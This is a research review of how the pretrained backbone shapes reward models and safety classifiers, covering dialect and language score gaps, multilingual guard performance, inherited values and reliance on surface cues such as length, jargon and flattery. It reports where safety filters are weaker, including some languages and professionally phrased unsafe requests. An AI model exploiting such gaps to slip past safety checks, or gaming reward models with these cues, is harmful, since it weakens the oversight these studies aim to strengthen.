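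A language model's predictions depend on its input tokens and its weights. Once both dialects are split into single characters, the remaining gap must come from how the weights process their different spellings and grammar. But the model learned those weights with the normal tokenizer. If uneven splitting made the dialect harder to learn during pretraining, switching to characters afterwards would not fix that. Wegmann and colleagues' results avoid this problem because their models used different tokenizers from the start of pretraining, and a vocabulary close to single characters still gave no advantage on dialect.

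Elle also compared gradients, which show how training on a text would change a model's weights. A model that responded mainly to meaning should have similar gradients for two versions of the same problem. Elle computed the gradient of the pretraining loss for each text in nine base models (models without instruction tuning), compressed it to 8,192 numbers, and measured cosine similarity:

| Text compared with a standard English problem | Average gradient similarity |
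|---|---|
| An unrelated standard English problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters removed | 0.36 |
| The same problem in African American Language | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

The dialect version's gradient was less similar to the original's than an unrelated problem's gradient was. Elle concludes that models find dialect text harder to learn from. Misspelled and oddly capitalized copies show a similar pattern, so the comparison supports the narrower conclusion that wording and spelling affect the gradient more than meaning does. The unrelated problems may also share much of the original's formatting, which would make their gradients more similar to the original's.

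The loss is more direct evidence that the models handle African American Language less well. It was about 0.56 higher per token in that dialect, so the models gave the correct next token about 43% less probability on average. The gap appeared in all nine base models, so instruction tuning cannot be its only source. But Elle trained no models, so the study can't show which part of pretraining produced it.

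### Why reward models show no consistent dialect penalty

If reward models simply inherited this difficulty, they might be expected to score dialect text lower. Elle tested ten of them and found no such pattern. Each model scored the same correct answer to the same problem, with the question in one dialect or the other. A positive difference means a higher score when the question was in standard English:

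| Type of problem | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Eight of the ten models had a significant overall preference, but the direction varied. The research institute Ai2 made one reward model from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and another from its instruction-tuned version. The first scored standard English questions 0.41 higher on average, and the second scored them 0.19 lower. The two share the same pretraining, so pretraining alone did not determine the direction.

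A simple penalty on dialect words does not explain the preference either. Elle scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, using Christian and colleagues' method. Tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "lil" and "wanna", scored higher on average than tokens that appeared only in standard English, such as "Calculate". But these tokens have different meanings, so the result is weak evidence about how the models score the same content in two dialects.

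The Bradley-Terry loss, which is usually used to train reward models, helps explain the instability. It does not determine how scores should compare across different prompts. Elle makes this kind of comparison because it changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. A model can therefore score standard English higher on algorithm problems and lower on planning problems without increasing the loss.

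The backbone may still influence these scores. Four of Elle's ten models are Skywork-Reward-V2 versions, which share their preference data. The two with Qwen3 backbones scored standard English questions higher, by 0.32 and 0.48. The smaller Llama version showed no significant difference, and the larger one scored those questions 0.22 lower. The direction therefore varied with the model family even though the preference data was the same. But the results also changed across tasks and between the two Ai2 models, which is equally strong evidence against a dialect preference being a fixed product of the backbone.

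Mire and colleagues' accuracy test avoids this problem because it compares two responses to the same prompt. A reward model can be worse at choosing between answers in a dialect without scoring that dialect lower overall.

### Higher scores in languages with less training text

The same gap in the Bradley-Terry loss matters more across languages. A reward model can add a constant to every score in one language without changing how it ranks responses in that language. But a filter that accepts every response above a fixed score will be more lenient in a language with a higher constant.

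Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that four reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. They used RewardBench and its professional translations into 22 languages. The rank correlation between score and amount of web text was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew scored near the top, and English scored lowest.

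Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for all languages, at the median score for each model and test category. In the averaged results, the share of responses accepted differed by up to 43 points between languages. On safety items, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a Llama backbone accepted 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones, so harmful responses would be more likely to pass such a filter in Ukrainian. This problem would be hard to detect from the usual benchmark score, because the model's accuracy at choosing the better response was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

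The backbone's unfamiliarity with a language could be one cause of the shift in scores. Zhou and colleagues measured each response's surprisal, the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the backbone assigned to its tokens. Languages with higher surprisal received higher scores (rank correlation 0.81), but language still predicted the score after controlling for surprisal. Within a single language, chat responses with higher surprisal usually received lower scores. The backbone's difficulty with particular responses therefore cannot explain the whole shift.

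Two reward models with a Llama backbone had more similar patterns across languages (a correlation of 0.59) than most pairs of models from different families. Inheritance from the backbone could explain this, but so could similar preference data, and the study did not retrain different backbones on the same data to tell these explanations apart.

Correcting each language's average score reduced the differences in acceptance by about 61%, but the correction requires the filter to identify the language correctly. When the researchers put an English frame around Hindi text, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Under the wrong threshold, the model accepted 75% of the mixed responses instead of the intended 50%.

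### Separating the backbone from the safety data

Many safety classifiers also perform poorly outside English, but the cause is rarely clear from a low score. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on prompts in ten African languages, including Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba. About half the prompts were safe, so random guessing would give an F1 score of around 50. Nearly half the models scored 53.1 or lower. Models that were better at recognizing unsafe requests often had larger performance gaps between English and the African languages.

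As with Llama Guard 4, the weakness could come from pretraining, safety training or both. Azime and colleagues trained their own guards on the new data, and these matched models up to 30 times larger. But the new guards differ from the older ones in both backbone and data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more.

*BabelSafe* is even harder to interpret as a test of language. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote its prompts directly in 13 language settings, based on local AI regulations. Nine of the 11 existing guard systems they tested caught at most 21% of the unsafe requests phrased as ordinary professional questions. The rules change with the language, so a system may miss a request because of an unfamiliar rule, an unfamiliar language or the professional phrasing.

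Training several backbones on the same safety data gives a clearer comparison. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, used LoRA to fine-tune three models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. Their F1 scores on two benchmarks were:

| Backbone | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.9 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
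| Ministral-8B | 95.7 | 83.1 | 87.3 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 94.4 | 73.6 | 92.3 | 71.6 |

The smallest classifier matched the larger Qwen version in English but scored about 12 or 13 points lower in other languages. Both were trained on the same safety data, so the backbone must account for most of the difference. The smaller backbone may handle these languages less well, or it may have too few parameters to learn as much from the safety data. On a third benchmark, XSafety, the two Qwen versions scored almost equally badly outside English, at 35.3 and 33.2.

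Another approach is to leave a language out of fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on 86,000 English preference pairs. They also trained versions on machine translations of those pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. The English-trained models chose the better response in 70% to 79% of the tests in those four languages, and beat the models trained on each language by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average.

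The English preference data cannot have taught the models Korean, so their ability to judge Korean text must come largely from the backbone. English is not always the better training language, though. Poor translations may have held back the other models, and on Chinese chat responses the English-trained models did 11 to 14 points worse than those trained on Chinese. Reward models still tend to be less accurate outside English (*mR3*, 2025). One that Hong and colleagues tested, built by other developers, was 90.4% accurate in English and 71.5% in Korean.

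Classifiers can also apply safety training to languages it didn't cover. For *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) fine-tuned XLM-R, which was pretrained on 100 languages, on safety data in 13 of them. They tested it on 11 others with less training text, such as Hausa, Sinhala and Pashto, and report balanced performance across the two groups. XLM-R's pretraining data included all these languages, so the transfer probably comes from the backbone. However, the non-English tests were machine translations of English benchmarks, so they may contain little local slang or indirect phrasing.

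The most direct comparison is in *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which trained the same small classifier on vectors from six frozen embedding models, using mostly comments from Singaporean forums. Depending on the embedding model, F1 ranged from 44.6 to 88.1 on Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and other local languages, and from 3.8 to 66.6 on Tamil. The classifier and training data were the same, so these differences came from the backbones.

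Safety data made a similarly large difference. With the backbone and classifier fixed, training on local comments gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, which raised its score on a Singlish benchmark from 55.2 to 89.8. Some of that gain may come from learning the benchmark's definitions of harm, but it shows that fine-tuning can raise a poor score. *CultureGuard* (2025) likewise reports that a guard trained on data in nine languages improved on its English predecessor by 31% on multilingual benchmarks.

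Tamil shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of a weak backbone from those of too little safety training data. All the embedding models did worse on Tamil than the best one did on Singlish, and the training set contained almost no Tamil. Tan and colleagues tried adding machine-translated Tamil comments, but the scores fell, perhaps because the translator softened or misunderstood the abuse. Without good Tamil safety data, they could not tell how much of the weakness came from the backbones.

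## Do reward models keep the values of their backbone?

A reward model whose backbone handles Tamil badly has little basis for judging Tamil. Values pose a different problem, because a backbone may represent two answers equally well and still bias the reward model towards one of them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed the effect of base-model biases as an open question about reward models, and direct measurements followed two years later.

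### Scoring every one-word answer

Chatbots' values are hard to study because chatbots may refuse a question or answer it differently when the wording changes, whereas a reward model gives every response a score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used these scores in a method they call exhaustive token search. They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the results. This takes about 128,000 scorings for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model. The search is certain to find the model's highest-scoring one-token answer, although the candidates include word fragments, emoji and bits of code.

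They searched ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest score to "LOVE" and also favoured "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realization that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own). The one built on Llama 3.2 3B ranked three variants of "freedom" highest and "LOVE" fourth.

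The bottom of the lists differed too. The Gemma version gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama version to fragments of code. But both ranked words for minority groups near the bottom as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned this fault from the preference data, where such words may appear mostly in rejected, unsafe responses.

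One pair of models is weak evidence, so the researchers compared all ten rankings to see which factors went with similarity. Two rankings were more alike when their models shared a base model or developer, were similar in size, or had similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. With all four factors in one regression, leaderboard position explained most of the similarity, and the base model's contribution was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The regression may understate the backbone's role, because *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that the backbone affects accuracy, and therefore leaderboard position. Ten models are also too few to separate these factors well. For example, the effects of base model and size are hard to distinguish because three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six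 Llama models has more than 8 billion.

The search also showed that reward models overvalue common words. Scores rose with a word's frequency in English in all ten models when the question was about the "best" thing, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". Common words tend to be more positive, which could explain the first two results, so the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone. With that control, the effect appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

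Christian and colleagues suggest that this preference for common words comes from the backbone, which learned in pretraining to give them higher probability. This is a reasonable guess, since being common should not make a word a better answer to a question about the worst thing in the world. However, the preference data also contains many common words, and the study did not vary the backbone and the data separately.

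### Agency and communion

To go beyond striking examples, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten models again in 2026, using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers two broad human concerns. Agency is the pursuit of one's own goals, with words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom", and communion is about relationships with others, with words such as "love", "friends" and "family".

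They also expanded the set to 54 questions. Half asked about something good, combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word. The other half did the same for something bad.

On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. This suggests the models weren't simply favouring certain words, since they would then have ranked those words highly whatever the question.

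The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43, measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. If both families followed a bell curve, a value picked at random from the higher family would be higher than one from the lower family about 61% of the time, so the two overlap a good deal.

The highest-scoring answers show the same overlap. On average, the top ten tokens for Gemma-based models included five communion words, such as love and friendship, and no agency words, such as freedom and opportunity. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both families therefore reward communion, but Llama-based models give agency words more of the top scores than Gemma-based models do.

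A second word list, based on moral foundations theory, gave less consistent results. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care reversed on the negative questions. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction even on questions about the worst thing in the world, so they may reflect the words themselves more than any value the models attach to them.

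### From log-probabilities to an implicit reward

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B show the same split in the probabilities they assign to agency and communion nouns. The split also reverses on negative questions, as it does in the reward models.

Christian and colleagues then compared the two backbones across their whole shared vocabulary by treating the difference between them as a reward model. The idea comes from the mathematics of training a chatbot on a reward. For a prompt $x$, such training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximize

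$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as its probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets how freely the model may move. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while keeping the probabilities' total at one, gives

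$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $Z_x$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z_x.$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. (The paper prints $\beta$ where this derivation gives $1/\beta$, which changes only the scale.) The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities therefore recovers the reward that would have turned the first model into the second. The algebra holds for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if neither came from the other. So the log-ratio of Llama's probabilities to Gemma's gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

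In practice, the plain log-ratio mostly picks out junk. Suppose Gemma gives a fragment of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write the fragment. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.2 and Llama gives it 0.6, the log-ratio is only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

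$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is the first model's probability and $q$ the second's. This mixture-weighted log-ratio is about 0.44 for "Freedom" in the example and almost zero for the code. The researchers chose it from eight candidates after checking which could recover the ten authority words they had planted in a copy of Gemma. One other candidate did equally well, but the mixture-weighted score has the advantage that swapping the two models only flips its sign.

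For the "greatest thing ever" question, the highest-scoring token on Llama's side was "Freedom". On Gemma's side it was the marker for bold text, followed by "Love", so the score evidently reflects formatting habits as well as values. The split is also not perfectly clean, since "Friend" came sixth on Llama's side. But across 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" always scored higher than "Love", which was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens.

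The gap also tended to grow with model size, which Christian and colleagues read as a sign that scaling up does not remove the difference. Part of the growth could come from the weighting. If larger models concentrate their probability on their top answer, its score rises even if the ranking of answers stays the same.

It is less clear how the preference gets from a backbone's probabilities into a reward model's scores. A backbone computes the probability of "Love" from the vector before the word, whereas a reward model scores the word from a vector that includes it. Both calculations use the same layers, and Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work. An implicit reward is also not a reliable stand-in for a trained reward model, since *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) examines why implicit reward models generalize worse than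 those with a scoring head.

### The same training on different backbones

The controlled training runs introduced earlier are stronger evidence, because only the backbone differed. Christian and colleagues trained the Llama and Gemma versions on either 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset or 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset. Every run used rank-32 LoRA and made two passes through its data. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the exhaustive token search on each copy.

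In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints and settled about a third of the way through training, with the Llama version still ranking agency words higher and the Gemma version ranking communion words higher. The largest changes in word rankings brought the two models closer together. The Gemma version moved "choice" up and "neighbors" and "volunteers" down, while the Llama version moved "families" and "marriages" up and "accuracy" and "decision" down.

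A new scoring head can't rank answers meaningfully before training. The first copy had already been trained on 16,000 pairs, and both versions had been trained on the same ones. The backbone therefore passes on a tendency to learn one ranking more easily than another, and training on the preference data turns that tendency into scores.

The gap may persist because few preference pairs probably depend on whether freedom is better than love. Two reward models can both fit the data well and still disagree about a choice that the data hardly cover. The right preference pairs could resolve this disagreement because it is between answers to a single prompt, unlike the comparisons across dialects and languages.

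More data did help in some runs:

| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Llama and Qwen | 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, from another developer | More than 630,000 | Remained |

Christian and colleagues conclude that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that the choice of dataset matters little. That figure is only a rough guide. Each dataset size seems to have had one run per backbone with a fixed random seed, so we don't know how much the results vary by chance, and models given more pairs also trained for longer. In the Skywork runs, the gap stopped narrowing before the models had gone through all the pairs once, which is hard to explain if the number of pairs is what matters.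 If the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does, the later pairs would have had less influence.

The Qwen result came from an exploratory extension with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its reward model favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and on the Skywork data the gap showed no sign of narrowing. This preference is clearer in the average rank of the listed words than in the model's top answers. For example, at the end of training, its top token for the greatest thing ever was "ERCHANTABILITY", a piece of a word common in software licences.

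The models trained on more than 630,000 pairs are a less direct test of how much data it takes to erase the difference, because their developer kept the language-modelling head and added a penalty that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text. This probably keeps the representations closer to their starting point, so the penalty may have stopped the extra data from erasing the difference.

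### What the comparison can establish

The controlled runs support a causal claim only for two small backbones trained with LoRA. Full fine-tuning might have closed the gap sooner. The ten RewardBench models show the same pattern at sizes up to 27 billion parameters, but their training data and methods varied.

Most of the tests also rely on one-word answers, whereas reward models normally judge whole paragraphs. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens by repeatedly swapping in tokens that raised the score. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" included the phrase "authentic Love", as expected from the single-token results. But the examples come from a Gemma-based model, so they don't test whether the difference between model families persists in longer answers. A preference for one word over another might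 have little effect on the score of a full answer that discusses both.

The 2026 study also did not train a chatbot on these reward models, so the effect on users is unknown. In principle, the effect could compound when the chatbot and the reward model share a backbone. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns of this for writing style, where a reward model may give inflated scores to text that sounds like its own base model.

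A difference between families also doesn't show which family is wrong. People disagree about whether freedom matters more than love, and a developer might reasonably want a reward model that favours either. The difference is a problem mainly because developers rarely consider it when choosing a backbone, and because a reward model is supposed to reflect the preferences of the people who labelled its data.

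Comparing families can also miss a value that they all share. The 2025 study partly checks for this by comparing reward models with volunteers on a website, who choose between pairs of things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. The volunteers' ranking, based on 1.8 million choices, had an average correlation of 0.29 with the reward models' rankings, which had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. The volunteers are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, but the models' agreement with each other suggests a shared bias that swapping one backbone for another would not reveal. This bias could come from similar pretraining text or similar preference data.

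### Do chatbots keep these differences too?

The closest thing to an independent replication is a study of chatbots by Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, which examined the conflict between honesty and kindness. They described situations to the model, such as a friend asking about a cake that deserves one star out of five, and had it choose a reply from options of varying frankness. They used its choices to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

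They trained eight versions, one for each combination of two backbones (Qwen2.5-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct), two preference datasets and two training methods. One dataset emphasized truthfulness and following instructions, and the other put more emphasis on harmlessness. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. After that, the backbone seemed to have a more lasting influence than the dataset or the training method. The reward-model runs followed a similar course, though the values and the measure were different. But both backbones had already been through instruction tuning, so the differences between them may not come from pretraining.

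A study of a single model suggests a larger role for later training. The LessWrong post *where do llm values come from* examines Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy from every training stage. The test used about 44,000 requests, each forcing an implicit choice between two of 265 values. The ranking of values changed most during instruction tuning and during direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Many of these changes tracked the model's general willingness to refuse requests, which rose during instruction tuning and fell during direct preference optimization.

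The two results are compatible, because training can change two models a lot and still leave them different from each other. A study of one model cannot detect that remaining difference. The Olmo results suggest that reward models keep some of their backbone's values more than others. Preference datasets contain many examples of refusal and compliance for a model to learn from, but probably far fewer that set agency against communion.

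### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Other researchers have compared reward models with the opinions of actual groups of people. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven older reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every answer option, and a softmax function turned the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey. The alignment between a model $M$ and a group $G$ was

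$$A(M,G) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_M(q),\,D_G(q))}{N-1}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_M$ and $D_G$ are the model's and the group's distributions of answers, and $N$ is the number of options. The Wasserstein distance $W$ measures how far one distribution would have to shift along the scale of options to match the other. A perfect match gives 1.

Overall alignment with people depended mainly on which model was tested. In a similar test based on conversations between people and chatbots, the models' alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Some of this variation may reflect the scale of the models' scores. Softmax converts scores of 2 and 0 for two options into 88% and 12%, but scores of 0.2 and 0 into 55% and 45%. A model with closely spaced scores will therefore look like a divided population, which surveys often find.

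The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was much more stable across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models tended to be closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle treats this as a consistent social bias. A simpler explanation could be that groups whose members disagree more will be closer to any model that spreads its percentages evenly.

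The models varied more on stereotypes. One test includes questions such as whether a Christian or a Muslim suspect probably planted a bomb, sometimes without enough information to tell. Two reward models from OpenAssistant, both built on the Pythia backbone, tended to favour the answer that the culprit was unknown. A third OpenAssistant model, built on DeBERTa, tended to favour the stereotyped answer. The backbone could have contributed to this difference, but the comparison did not hold the training data fixed.

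Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a description of a person, such as their sex or age, to the prompt. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the description. A developer therefore can't count on a prompt to correct a reward model's opinions.

Political opinions are a better test of where such preferences come from, because researchers can remove politics from the training data. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three existing reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Human preference data could explain that, so the researchers trained new reward models from three sizes of Pythia to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets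 of facts that contained little political material, and removed what they found.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the new reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues then checked whether wording could explain the lean, for instance if false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negations. A simple model based only on sequences of up to three words showed a similar lean on one dataset, but its results had no clear relation to those of the reward models on the other three.

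With political content removed and wording mostly ruled out, the backbone is a plausible source of the left lean. Fulay and colleagues left the question open, and they could not test whether another model family would lean differently because they built all their new reward models from Pythia. They cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that base models tended to lean right and moved left only after fine-tuning. If that holds for Pythia, its reward models did not simply copy the opinions the backbone expressed. Pythia may have learned in pretraining to associate scientific facts with left-leaning positions, so that training it to reward the facts also raised the scores of those positions.

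## Why do reward models and classifiers rely on surface features?

Reward models also learn cruder associations than the one between facts and left-leaning positions. Many give higher scores to answers that use bullet points or sound confident, even when the content is no better.

A fine-tuned model comes to rely on a surface feature when two conditions hold. First, the training data has too few examples where the feature leads to the wrong answer. Second, the pretrained model makes the feature easy to extract, which matters because training tends to settle on whatever reduces the loss soonest.

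### An early test

This account goes back to a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. In the fine-tuning data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were labeled "implies". But probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy, so the classifier didn't use the better information available in them.

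Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities predict which feature a model will use. One is the evidence against the spurious feature, which is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the true one. The other is extractability, which is how easily the model can learn to detect a feature.

They measured extractability by description length. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the sentences. The sender transmits a first block of $n_1$ labels at full cost, trains a classifier on it, uses the classifier's predictions to compress the next block, and continues in this way. With $K$ possible labels, the total number of bits is

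$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the classifier trained on the first $i$ blocks. Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels with a first block of 100. If the classifier then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, the total is about 113 bits. If it manages only 0.8, the total is about 390 bits. The first feature is easier to extract.

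One task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The true feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the spurious one. If 1% of 2,000 training sentences are of this second type, only 20 contradict the spurious rule, and a classifier that used only that rule would still be right on 99% of the training sentences.

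Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets like this and varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50%. For each, they recorded the smallest share at which the model classified almost perfectly. The easier the true feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the true feature was easier to extract, models tended to use it even if both features fit the training labels equally well.

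Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They also measured extractability by fine-tuning the whole model, so the measure reflects what the pretrained model learns quickly as well as what its vectors already contain.

### Later tests and a theory

Experiments that vary the pretraining give stronger evidence of a cause. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) compared RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text. The fine-tuning data fitted two rules equally well, one grammatical and one superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Models learned to detect grammatical features well before they began to rely on them over superficial ones, which happened only after abundant pretraining. Since the fine-tuning data didn't favor either rule, the models' choice between them must have come largely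 from the pretrained model.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 trained with rewards instead of labels. GPT-2 had to write positive text if the prompt contained the true feature and negative text otherwise. For one true feature that was easy to detect, counterexamples in 1% of the prompts were enough to stop GPT-2 from relying on the spurious feature. When the true feature depended on counting spaces, counterexamples were needed in 50% of the prompts. The paper left out runs in which GPT-2 failed to learn the basic task, so the pattern may be less regular in practice.

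Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of how the two conditions combine. They treat a learner as choosing the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost,

$$C(p) = L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A sound rule beats a spurious one once

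$$N > \frac{L_{\text{sound}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{sound}}}.$$

If the sound rule takes 500 more bits to describe than a rule based on surface features and saves 0.05 bits per example, the learner needs more than 10,000 examples before it switches. The number of extra bits depends on what the learner already knows. If the backbone already represents correctness well, a rule based on correctness takes fewer bits to describe, so the learner needs fewer examples to switch to it.

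The theory also predicts that more data can hurt, because a learner with enough examples can adopt complicated rules that work only for the sources in its training set. Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on images of coloured digits, and the networks switched rules much as expected. Language models seem less predictable. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) raised the level of spurious correlation in fine-tuning data from 10% to 90%. Performance often fell, but not always.

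### What preference data leave open

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined a Skywork preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs where only one answer used a list or similar structure, annotators had preferred the structured answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

They then tested four reward models trained on this dataset, two with Gemma backbones and two with Llama backbones. A language model rewrote answers to add a single feature, such as jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Averaged over five features, the correlation between the amount of a feature and preference was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The models and people disagreed most often about jargon and vagueness, preferring different answers in more than half of the pairs. A slight imbalance in the data can therefore become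 a strong preference in the model, as one would expect if jargon is easier to detect than expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged their results over the four models, so we can't tell from these figures how much the backbone matters.

More training can weaken these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not overvalued these features before and the new pairs made them undervalue them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead adds pairs of equally good responses, chosen for how they affect the model's reliance on spurious features.

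A model can score well on a benchmark while relying on surface features, since the benchmark can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for such cues in RewardBench 2. In one of the benchmark's six subsets, nine of the ten strongest cues involved properties such as length and formatting, not particular words. In another, which tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant.

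### Five reward models and five biases

*One Bias After Another* is the broadest comparison of current reward models and examines five. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from Ai2, is built on the same instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the first Skywork model. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times that length. An unbiased model would prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. To test the effect of expressed uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how much accuracy fell on four sets of questions. To test for position bias, they moved the correct answer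 among options A to D.

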